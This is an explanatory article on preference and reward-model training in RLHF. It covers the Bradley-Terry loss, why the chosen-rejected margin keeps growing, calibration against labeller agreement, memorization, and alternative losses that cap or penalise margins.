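# Reward margins in preference model training: growth, overconfidence and calibration

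## What the chosen-rejected margin is and what training does to it

The chosen-rejected margin is the score a reward model gives to the response a person preferred, minus the score it gives to the response the person rejected. A reward model is a language model adapted to read a prompt and a response and output a single score instead of text. Developers train it so that its scores reflect people's preferences, then use those scores to train another language model, the policy, by reinforcement learning. This whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The average margin usually keeps growing as the reward model trains, which can be a good or bad sign.

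Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine ranked responses yield 36 preference pairs, each with the higher-ranked response labelled chosen and the other rejected. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers pick between two responses at every step of a conversation, and called the model trained on these choices a preference model, another name for a reward model.

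### One pair, from prompt to loss

Skywork, which develops openly released reward models, publishes a worked example with them. The prompt is a school arithmetic problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits the rest equally among herself and her two siblings. One response divides nine apples by three people and answers 3. The other leaves Jane out, divides by two to get 4.5, and answers 4. A labeller would mark the first response as chosen and the second as rejected.

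The reward model scores the two responses separately. In the common design, for which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives code, a small linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into the score. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored the correct answer 0.56 and the wrong one −8.5, so the margin is 9.06. The margin would be negative if the model had scored the wrong answer higher.

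To train on such scores, developers need a rule that connects them to human choices. Nearly all of them take it from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

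P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Only the score difference enters the formula. Applied to a preference pair, it turns the margin m into a stated probability σ(m) that a labeller prefers the chosen response. As Ouyang and colleagues put it, the difference represents the log odds of the preference. A margin of 1 thus stands for odds of about 2.7 to 1, and every further unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 again.

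Training raises the stated probability of the choices that labellers actually made. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m)

and the training program lowers its average over all pairs. This is ordinary maximum likelihood. If the language model's internal features stayed fixed and only the final layer learned, the whole exercise would be a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses, as Liu and colleagues show.

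| Margin | Stated probability of the labelled choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.049 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 |

A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss from pure guessing. Wrong margins can raise the loss far more than correct ones can lower it. Widening a correct margin from 2 to 3 lowers the loss by 0.078, while a single pair at −3 has a loss of more than 3. For badly wrong pairs, the loss is about equal to the absolute value of the margin. On the apples problem, with a margin of 9.06, the loss is about 0.0001.

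### What a shift leaves alone and a change of scale does not

Skywork ran the same two answers through other models. An 8-billion-parameter model of the same generation gave the right answer 13.69 and the wrong one −9.19, a margin of 22.9. A successor that Skywork released in 2025 gave them 23.0 and 3.59, a margin of 19.4. The successor scored the wrong answer higher than the 27-billion-parameter model had scored the right one, but this is not a fault in either model, because a score has no meaning on its own.

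This is because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the predicted probability, the loss or the ranking. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, since every pair compares two responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore give no information about the zero point, and developers who need one have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model before reinforcement learning so that answers written by their labellers scored 0 on average. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the manual page for the reward trainer in the widely used open-source library TRL, calls the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason and offers an optional extra loss term that pulls the scores towards zero.

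Scaling up all the scores by the same factor preserves the ranking of responses but changes every predicted probability other than 0.50. If the scores triple, for example, a margin of 1 becomes 3 and the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.95. Skywork's two first-generation models both score the correct apples answer higher, with margins of 9.06 and 22.9. Taken literally, the first margin means that a labeller would prefer the wrong answer about once in 8,600 comparisons, and the second means once in 8.6 billion. Skywork trained both models on roughly 80,000 pairs, far too few to establish odds of one in 8.6 billion.

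Most benchmarks of reward models report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, notes that this is the same as counting the pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a probability above 0.5. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure the size of the margin, and a pair at 0.51 counts the same as a pair at 0.9999.

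Two models with the same accuracy can have very different losses, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model correctly ranks 75% of held-out pairs, which are pairs kept out of training and used only for measurement. This rate is realistic, since the InstructGPT reward models agreed with their own training labellers about 72% of the time. Suppose also that every margin is 1.1 in size, positive on the pairs the model ranks correctly and negative on the others. The model then gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.75, which matches its accuracy, and its average loss is 0.56. If all the scores are then tripled, accuracy stays at 75% and the mean margin rises from 0.55 to 1.65, which would look like progress on a chart. But the stated probability rises to 0.96 and the average loss to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 the model would get by giving every pair even odds. The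 loss rises because tripling the scores also makes the model more confident on the quarter of pairs it gets wrong.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Accuracy does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about nine in ten of the days given a 90% chance of rain. If it falls on only seven in ten, the forecaster is overconfident, even if "rain" was the better bet every day.

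A reward model's calibration is checked on held-out preference pairs. A score difference of 2.2 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.9, so if the model is well calibrated, labellers should prefer the higher-scoring response in about nine out of ten pairs with that margin. The model is overconfident if they prefer it less often than predicted. A single label only agrees or disagrees with the model, so detecting overconfidence requires grouping many pairs with similar margins. A calibration error then summarizes the gap between predicted probabilities and observed preference rates in one number.

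Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the best of four responses. They measured calibration by converting each model's scores into probabilities. The correlation was strong but not perfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. They suggest that a small error in these tasks can make the whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. Accuracy is therefore a useful hint about calibration but a poor replacement for measuring it. The benchmark is also built around picking one best answer, whereas human labellers can disagree about which answer is best.

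### What a training run records

Someone training a reward model sees a handful of curves. According to Hugging Face, TRL's trainer records the following quantities, averaged over each logging interval (ten training steps by default):

- the loss
- the accuracy
- the margin, averaged over pairs
- the lowest, mean and highest score

It also records figures such as the learning rate and the size of the gradients, but neither a measure of calibration nor the spread of the margins. A mean margin of 2 may come from a model that separates every pair by 2, or from one that separates half of the pairs by 3.5 and the other half by 0.5. Accuracy is 100% in both cases. The average loss differs (0.13 against 0.25), but a single average cannot show how the margins are spread.

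By default, the trainer goes through the data three times and runs no evaluation on held-out pairs. During the first pass, the model hasn't yet trained on the pairs being logged, so the logged accuracy is a fair but noisy guide to accuracy on new data of the same kind, unless the data contain near-duplicates. From the second pass on, the curves describe pairs the model has already trained on. With these defaults, the margin may therefore rise because the model is getting better at distinguishing responses in new pairs or because it is fitting pairs it has already seen.

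### From score to reward

After reward-model training, the scores are used individually rather than compared in pairs. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. For a response y to a prompt x, the basic objective is to maximize r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to every score still does not change the best policy under this formula, but changing the scale does. Doubling every score has the same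 effect as halving β. The formula also lacks the sigmoid that flattens large margins during reward-model training, so a score that is too extreme enters the reward at full size.

### Three readings of a rising margin

The most natural reading of a growing margin is that the model is learning to tell good responses from bad ones. A model that cannot do this has margins around zero, so the margin has to grow somewhat if the model learns anything. Lambert's exercise for beginners is to train a small reward model and watch whether the margin grows. *APLOT* (2025) goes further and treats narrow separation between chosen and rejected scores as a defect of ordinary Bradley-Terry training, especially on hard pairs. It proposes a modified loss that pushes the scores further apart.

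A second possibility is that the model is memorizing its training pairs. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes reward models that memorized heavily and whose performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization of each pair. For each of two preference datasets, PRISM and Community, they trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets, arranged so that each pair was in 20 of them. They then compared the probability the model assigned to the labelled choice when it had trained on the pair and when it had not.

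The model did well on most pairs whether or not they had been in training, so memorization was far from a full explanation. But when users had rated the chosen response far above the rejected one, the model's stated probability was high if the pair had been in training. If it had not, the probability was barely better than for other pairs, except at the extremes. The model was widening its margins on easy pairs without learning to recognize easy pairs in general. The training loss for PRISM used the users' ratings and so treated such pairs differently from the start, which complicates the result there. But the pattern also appeared for Community, whose loss did not use the ratings. The main experiments used a model with only one billion parameters, though Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a smaller rerun with a larger model.

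The remaining explanation for margin growth is overconfidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which a Bradley-Terry model's predicted probabilities converge to 1, and proposes a penalty to restrain the excessive margin growth that accompanies it. Overconfidence does not require memorization. The model with tripled scores ranked held-out pairs exactly as well as before, but its margins on them were too large for a model that is wrong a quarter of the time.

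Generalization, memorization and overconfidence can all occur in one run, in proportions that vary by stage and by kind of pair. Each raises the mean margin on the training set, so that curve can't show how much each contributed. Separating generalization from memorization requires held-out pairs, and detecting overconfidence requires comparing the model's predicted probabilities with labellers' choices.

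## How large the margin should be

The right size for a margin depends on how far labellers agree. Suppose a share p of labellers prefers response A to response B. A calibrated reward model then gives A a stated probability of p. Since the stated probability is the sigmoid of the score difference, that difference must be

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The target margin is 1.10 at 75% labeller agreement and 2.20 at 90%. A developer who knows roughly how often labellers agree can therefore calculate the target before training starts.

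### The target, the loss floor and the logged margin

Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss leads to the same target. If one randomly picked labeller judges the pair, A becomes the chosen response with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − p, so widening the gap lowers the loss until the predicted probability σ(d) reaches p, and raises it after that. The minimum loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.562 at 75% agreement. No model can average less than this on new pairs of the same kind.

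The margin on a training chart should be smaller than d, because it follows the label. When the labeller picks A, the margin is +d. When the labeller picks B, B becomes the chosen response and the same two scores give −d. The mean margin of a calibrated model is therefore

p·d − (1 − p)·d = (2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p))

If labellers split 75 to 25 on every pair, a calibrated model's score differences are 1.10, but its average margin is only 0.55 because the margin is negative when a label goes against the majority. A developer who trained until the average margin reached 1.10 would get score differences of 2.20, and the model would assign 90% probability to responses that only 75% of labellers prefer.

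| Share preferring A | Calibrated score difference | Mean logged margin | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.688 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.76 | 0.325 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.65 | 0.199 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.50 | 0.056 |

The mix of pairs matters as much as the average agreement. If half of the pairs have 95% agreement and half have 55%, a model that always picks the majority's favourite has an accuracy of 75%. If it is calibrated, its mean margin is about 1.34, nearly all of it from the clear pairs, and its lowest loss is 0.443. For a given accuracy, a calibrated model's mean margin is smallest when all pairs have the same agreement, because the formula curves upwards in p. An accuracy of 75% on held-out pairs therefore implies a mean margin of at least 0.55 for a calibrated model but sets no maximum.

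These targets also assume that the model always identifies the response the majority prefers. Suppose agreement is 75% on every pair, but the model identifies the majority's favourite in only 80% of them. A labeller then agrees with the model's choice 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). If the model cannot distinguish the pairs it gets wrong from those it gets right, its score differences should be 0.62 and its mean margin 0.19.

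### How often labellers agree

Most published figures give the rate at which two labellers make the same choice, which has to be converted to p. Two labellers both pick A or both pick B at a rate of p² + (1 − p)², so if 75% of labellers favour one side, two of them agree only 62.5% of the time. An agreement rate of a corresponds to p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) is a dataset of 1,350 pairs of actions by AI agents that handle private information. At least two people judged each pair, and they agreed 78.1% of the time. The dataset's developers had kept a pair only if at least two of three AI judges preferred the same one, which probably removed many close calls.

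| Labellers | Two labellers agree | Share p, if all pairs are alike | Calibrated score difference | Mean logged margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training group | 72.6% | 84% | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 87% | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 78.1% | 87% | 1.94 | 1.46 |

Real pairs vary in how much labelers agree on them. At the other extreme, an agreement of 72.6% could arise if labelers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the average majority share would then be only 72.6%. The best accuracy any model could reach on the InstructGPT labels is therefore between 73% and 84%, and the actual reward models reached 72.4%.

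Agreement can be much lower between different groups. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, even though the dataset excluded comparisons where the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they first called one response much better, and in 59% where they called it slightly better. The sample is small, but a person who picks the same side 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time, and an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of 1.39.

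Counting votes on each pair overstates agreement when there are few votes. If four people voted by tossing coins, the average majority would be 69%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists average majorities of 84% for a set of Reddit summaries, 74% for the HelpSteer2 dataset and 63% for MultiPref. The summaries had seven or eight votes per pair, for which coin tosses would give about 65%, so the labellers clearly did agree. HelpSteer2 had three or four votes on average, and its 74% is hardly distinguishable from chance. MultiPref's 63% is below what four coin tosses would give, presumably because its annotators could also declare a tie. A better source for vote shares is the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, although even ten coin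 tosses would give an average majority of 62%.

### Two meanings of a preference probability

A stated probability of 0.6 for A can mean either that the next annotator has a 60% chance of picking A or that A has a 60% chance of being the better response. More data affects these two probabilities differently. If 600 of 1,000 annotators pick A, the chance that the next one does is still about 0.6, and the calibrated score difference is 0.41. But it is practically certain that most people in that population prefer A. If "better" means "preferred by most people", the probability that A is better is close to 1 and would justify a very large margin.

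On a factual question, the probability that a labeller picks an answer can differ even more from the probability that the answer is correct. If a fifth of labellers overlook an arithmetic error, the next labeller will pick the correct answer with probability 0.8, even though that answer is correct with probability 1.

Training on individual labels teaches the model to predict the next annotator's choice. Bai and colleagues meant this when they wrote that scores should predict the probability that humans prefer a response. Training on majority votes moves the target towards the probability that most labellers prefer the response. If 75% of labellers prefer response A, a panel of three picks A 84% of the time and a panel of five 90%, so the calibrated score difference rises from 1.10 for individual labels to 1.69 and then 2.16. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han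 and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in models trained on majority labels, which had larger margins than models trained on vote shares.

The next annotator's choice also depends on whom the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on the MultiPref pairs, each judged by two people from each group. On the 2,885 pairs where both members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A model can therefore be calibrated for one group and overconfident for the other.

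### AI judges and checkable answers

Labels from AI judges usually vary less than labels from people. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples and AI annotators on more than 90%. If annotators were equally likely to disagree on every pair, the right score differences would be about 2.1 for the human labels and 2.9 for the AI labels. A single judge that labels the whole dataset can be even more predictable. If it would choose the same response 99% of the time, the score difference should be 4.6.

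Such margins reflect how predictable the judge's labels are, not how often people agree with them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three AI judges on prompts without an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with humans only about 70%. A preference model could therefore be right to predict a judge's next label with 99% confidence, but if people agree with that label 70% of the time, their preferences justify a score difference of only 0.85.

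An AI judge's preference can also depend on the order of the responses. Jha found that three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. If a developer shows the responses in random order and asks once, the label on such a pair is equally likely to favor either response, so the calibrated score difference is 0. *PrivacyAlign* uses an AI judge to score each pair in both orders and averages the results.

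Margins should be largest for pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If an answer key decides the label, p is 1, so the formula gives no finite target and the loss floor is 0. The model's ability to spot the error then limits how large the margin should be. If a model picks the right answer in 95% of such pairs and cannot distinguish the pairs it gets wrong from the rest, its score differences should be 2.94. Skywork's margin of 9.06 on the apples problem is therefore consistent with the label, but it may be too large for the model's accuracy on such pairs.

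Judgments of correctness can be nearly as stable as an answer key. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) derived preference pairs from AI judgments of, for example, whether a legal answer was correct and faithful to its sources. Other AI judges preferred the same answer in 91.7% of 1,220 pairs and the opposite answer in 1.2%. Excluding the remaining pairs, the odds of agreement are 75 to 1, which corresponds to a score difference of 4.3.

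A developer with mixed data should therefore calculate the target separately for each kind of pair. Suppose 60% of pairs are open-ended chats on which two labellers agree 70% of the time, and 40% are mathematics problems whose labels a capable model can predict 99% of the time. The expected mean margin is at least 0.94 for the chats and about 4.5 for the mathematics, or about 2.4 overall. A mean margin of 2.4 on chats alone would suggest overconfidence, unless labellers were nearly unanimous on many of them.

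### Is disagreement a signal or noise?

Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble of reward models to predict how annotators disagree. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate policy, so that some of the policies reflect minority preferences.

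They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard in general, even with one prompt and known vote shares. But an ensemble with on the order of 1/ε models can always achieve an error of at most ε, however many annotators there are. In experiments, they added models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single model that casts an all-or-nothing vote for the majority's favourite.

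That comparison ignores the size of the margin. On a pair with 75% agreement, an all-or-nothing vote has a squared error of 0.0625, whereas a single Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 1.10 has none. The experiments therefore do not show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one calibrated reward model. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that a small margin is ambiguous. As Fang and colleagues point out, a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin, so a score difference near 0 may mean that nobody cares which response they get, or that half of the labellers strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

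The opposing view is that disagreement is mostly noise and that developers should remove it. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair because they thought the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives a similar reason, namely to avoid tasks whose "ground-truth preference cannot be confidently estimated".

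Reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, about ten points above earlier models. The data was filtered but also came from specialist annotators, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed. Filtering makes labels look more reliable. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a measure of agreement beyond chance rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers kept the three closest ratings and removed untrusted annotators. Keeping the closest ratings would raise agreement even if all the ratings were random. A model trained on filtered labels learns margins that suit them, and these may be too large for unfiltered labels.

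Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagree in *Diverging Preferences*. They found that annotators had opposing preferences that were more than slight in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read a sample of the disagreements and attributed over 75% to causes such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In one example, a 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces was paired with a 53-word one. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

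This is good evidence that disagreement is not just carelessness, but it doesn't show that each person has a stable taste. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that someone torn between a long and a short answer may choose differently three days later. Whether annotators differ in taste or waver doesn't matter for predicting the next annotator's choice, since both lower p and call for a smaller margin. It does matter for finding the better response, because more votes can average out wavering but cannot settle a difference in taste.

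Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models make this adjustment. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. The average was still 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

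## Why the margin keeps growing

A calibrated model has a finite target margin for every pair on which labellers disagree. But most training pairs have only one label, and the Bradley-Terry loss for a single label has no minimum, because widening the margin m always lowers it. The slope of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), where σ(m) is the model's probability for the label. The size of the slope falls quickly, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but it never reaches zero.

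Only the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly keep the margins from growing. The loss has a slope of size 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at +3, so one incorrect pair at −3 offsets about twenty correct ones at +3. Suppose all margins have the same size and the model ranks a share q of its training pairs correctly. The training loss is then lowest when that size is ln(q / (1 − q)), which is the formula for the calibrated target with training accuracy in place of labeller agreement. The best size is 4.60 at 99% accuracy and 6.91 at 99.9%. At 100% there is no best size, because doubling all the scores always lowers the loss on every pair.

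Disagreement among labellers limits the margin only while the model cannot fit individual labels. Suppose labellers split 75 to 25 on every pair, but the model has learned the labels of 99% of its training pairs. The training loss is then lowest at margins of 4.60. On new pairs, the model can agree with at most 75% of the labels, so with equally large margins its loss would be at least 1.16, about twice the minimum of 0.56.

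### Logistic regression on separable data

A dataset is separable if some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly. Training only the final layer of a reward model is a logistic regression on feature differences, and for logistic regression there is an exact account of what happens on separable data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

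w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights grow without limit, though ever more slowly, while their direction settles on the direction of ŵ.

The margin m grows logarithmically because of the shape of the loss. When m is large, the slope of the loss has a magnitude close to e^−m, so each training step adds an amount proportional to e^−m, and m grows like log t, where t is the number of steps. Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the smallest margins in the training set, which multiplies the model's predicted odds for those pairs by ten. Pairs that are easier to separate gain more.

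The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, while the distance to the final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 cuts the loss by a factor of about 100 but only halves the error in direction. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training can still improve a classifier after its training loss has become tiny, and even while its validation loss is rising. The direction alone decides the ranking, and it may still be improving while the growing scale raises the loss on held-out pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

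The word "margin" has a second meaning in this literature. The "maximum margin" that gradient descent approaches is the smallest margin in the training set divided by the length of the weight vector, and this ratio has an upper limit. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that classifiers with a large margin in this sense have guarantees on how well they generalize. These guarantees do not apply to the margin on a reward model's training chart, which can triple while the ratio stays the same.

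The final direction may also be a poor one for preference data. Late in training, the pairs with the smallest margins supply almost all of the gradient. Many of these are probably pairs where the labeller made a mistake or disagreed with the majority, because such pairs are the hardest to fit. A model that trains long enough to separate them is adapting its direction to the noisiest labels in the dataset.

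The theorem covers a fixed learning rate and fixed features. Soudry and colleagues stress that other optimizers can lead to a different direction, including Adam, whose variants are usually used to train language models. But on separable data, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, whichever optimizer is used. Creating one requires changing the loss or the labels, for example by penalizing large weights or using label smoothing.

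### Why one or two passes can be enough

Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data, and a run of a few hundred steps is far from the limit of infinite time. Large models can still come close to the separable case because they have so many parameters. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that when the data have far more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate them with high probability, whatever the labels. A reward model's final layer doesn't meet this condition, because it has only a few thousand weights for tens of thousands of pairs. But training usually adjusts the whole network. A model with three billion parameters trained on 50,000 pairs has 60,000 parameters per pair, so training can change the features until the final layer separates the pairs.

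During the first pass through the data, new labels still limit the margin's growth. If the model has become too confident, labels it has not yet seen contradict its predictions more often than it expects, and each contradiction produces a large corrective gradient. This effect is weak in two common situations. When a single AI judge has labelled all the data, its labels are so predictable that contradictions are rare. When developers build pairs from rankings, as with InstructGPT, each of nine ranked responses appears in eight pairs, so the model sees the same text repeatedly within one pass.

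Conflicting labels limit margin growth much less on the second pass through the training data, because a model that has memorized some of the labels can widen the margins on those comparisons, and the pass adds no new conflicting labels.

### Which part of the model grows

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the growth inside the network. The final layer, or head, multiplies a weight vector W by the model's internal state at the last token, called the hidden state h. The margin between a chosen response c and a rejected response r is therefore

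m = ‖W‖ · ‖h_c − h_r‖ · cos ψ

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between W and the hidden-state difference. The margin can grow because the head gets longer, because the two hidden states move apart, or because their difference turns towards W.

Hong and colleagues trained four models with one to three billion parameters, four times each, and the length of the head's weight vector W stayed near its starting value of 1. They explain this by the head's gradient, whose size is (1 − σ(m)) · ‖h_c − h_r‖. The second factor is small at the start of training, when the hidden states are close together, and the first is small by the time they have moved apart.

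A simpler explanation is the low learning rate. One pass over the 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps, and for the three-billion-parameter models the rate peaked at 0.000003 and declined to zero. An Adam-type optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move about 0.0006 in total. In a head of 2,000 to 3,000 weights, that changes the length by about 3% at most. The guide to TRL on Mintlify, a documentation service, lists a default learning rate of 0.0001, more than thirty times that peak. At that rate the head could grow considerably too, so a developer can't assume its length is constant.

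In the two three-billion-parameter models that Hong and colleagues tracked, the chosen and rejected hidden states moved apart, with the average length of h_c − h_r rising throughout the pass. The spread across pairs also grew, with a lengthening tail of pairs whose hidden states were very far apart. The gradient explains the direction of this movement, since every training step moves the chosen response's hidden state along W and the rejected one's the opposite way. Hong and colleagues do not report the angle between h_c − h_r and W, so it is unclear how much of the margin's growth came from better alignment with W.

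From these measurements they conclude that poor performance on new data comes mainly from excessive spread in the lengths of the hidden states. They call this poor performance "over-optimization", though they mean that the reward model overfits, not that a policy exploits it. But a growing distance between hidden states doesn't imply a growing spread in their lengths, because two vectors of equal length can be far apart if they point in different directions. For the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the plotted lengths all lie between about 174 and 186, a range of less than 7%, so much of the growing distance may come from differences in direction.

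### Ranking unseen prompts and unseen models

To test reward models on new data, Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, from a pool of 17 language models. ArmoRM, a published reward model, served as the gold reward model and chose the winner of every pair. The labels therefore contain no disagreement, so margins in this experiment can be too large only because the tested model makes mistakes.

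For each of 51,200 prompts, two random responses became the training pair. Four test sets then varied what was new:

- the other two responses to the training prompts
- responses from the same 17 models to new prompts
- responses from four new models to the training prompts
- responses from the four new models to new prompts

The first set has one pair per prompt, so Hong and colleagues measured accuracy. For the other sets, which have four responses per prompt, they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of response pairs that the two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

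With the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the three-billion-parameter Qwen reward model reached a tau of 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 on new prompts answered by new models. Barring ties, it ordered 85% and 79% of the response pairs, respectively, as ArmoRM did. Its accuracy on the first test set was also 85%, so new prompts alone did not reduce its accuracy, but new response models reduced it by about six percentage points.

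Hong and colleagues infer that reward models struggle with unfamiliar response styles and that preference data should come from many different language models. The new pairs may also have been harder to rank, regardless of style, because the responses were closer in quality. The original 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones such as Pythia-12B, whereas the four new ones were all recent models with at most about seven billion parameters.

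### Losses that cap, remove or boost the margin

If excessive margin growth causes the poor generalization, models should generalize better with a loss that restrains it and worse with one that encourages it. Hong and colleagues compared the plain loss with four alternatives.

The hinge loss is max(0, k − m), where m is the margin and k is a fixed threshold. Its slope is constant until the margin reaches k and zero after that, so a pair whose margin exceeds k no longer contributes to training. That pair's margin can still grow as a side effect of updates from other pairs.

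Before applying the sigmoid, the normalized loss divides the margin by √(r_c² + r_r²), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Training then can't lower the loss by multiplying all scores by the same positive number, because the ratio stays the same. The ratio can't exceed √2, so the probability inside the loss never rises above about 0.80.

The boosted loss adds −log σ(r_c) and −log σ(−r_r) to the plain loss. These terms separately push the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down, which widens the margin further.

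Hong and colleagues propose the last alternative, a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch near zero. The table gives Kendall's tau on the hardest test, which uses new prompts and new response models.

| Loss | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.507 | 0.609 | 0.557 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 0.513 | 0.610 | 0.556 | 0.569 |
| Normalized | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.451 | 0.528 |
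| Boosted | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.520 | 0.556 |
| Batch penalty | 0.521 | 0.631 | 0.557 | 0.611 |

The boosted loss did worse than the plain one in every model, as the hypothesis predicts. The hinge, which caps the margin, helped slightly in both Llama models and hurt in both Qwen models. The normalized loss did worst. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the length of the hidden state carries useful information, and that penalizing it mildly is better than removing it.

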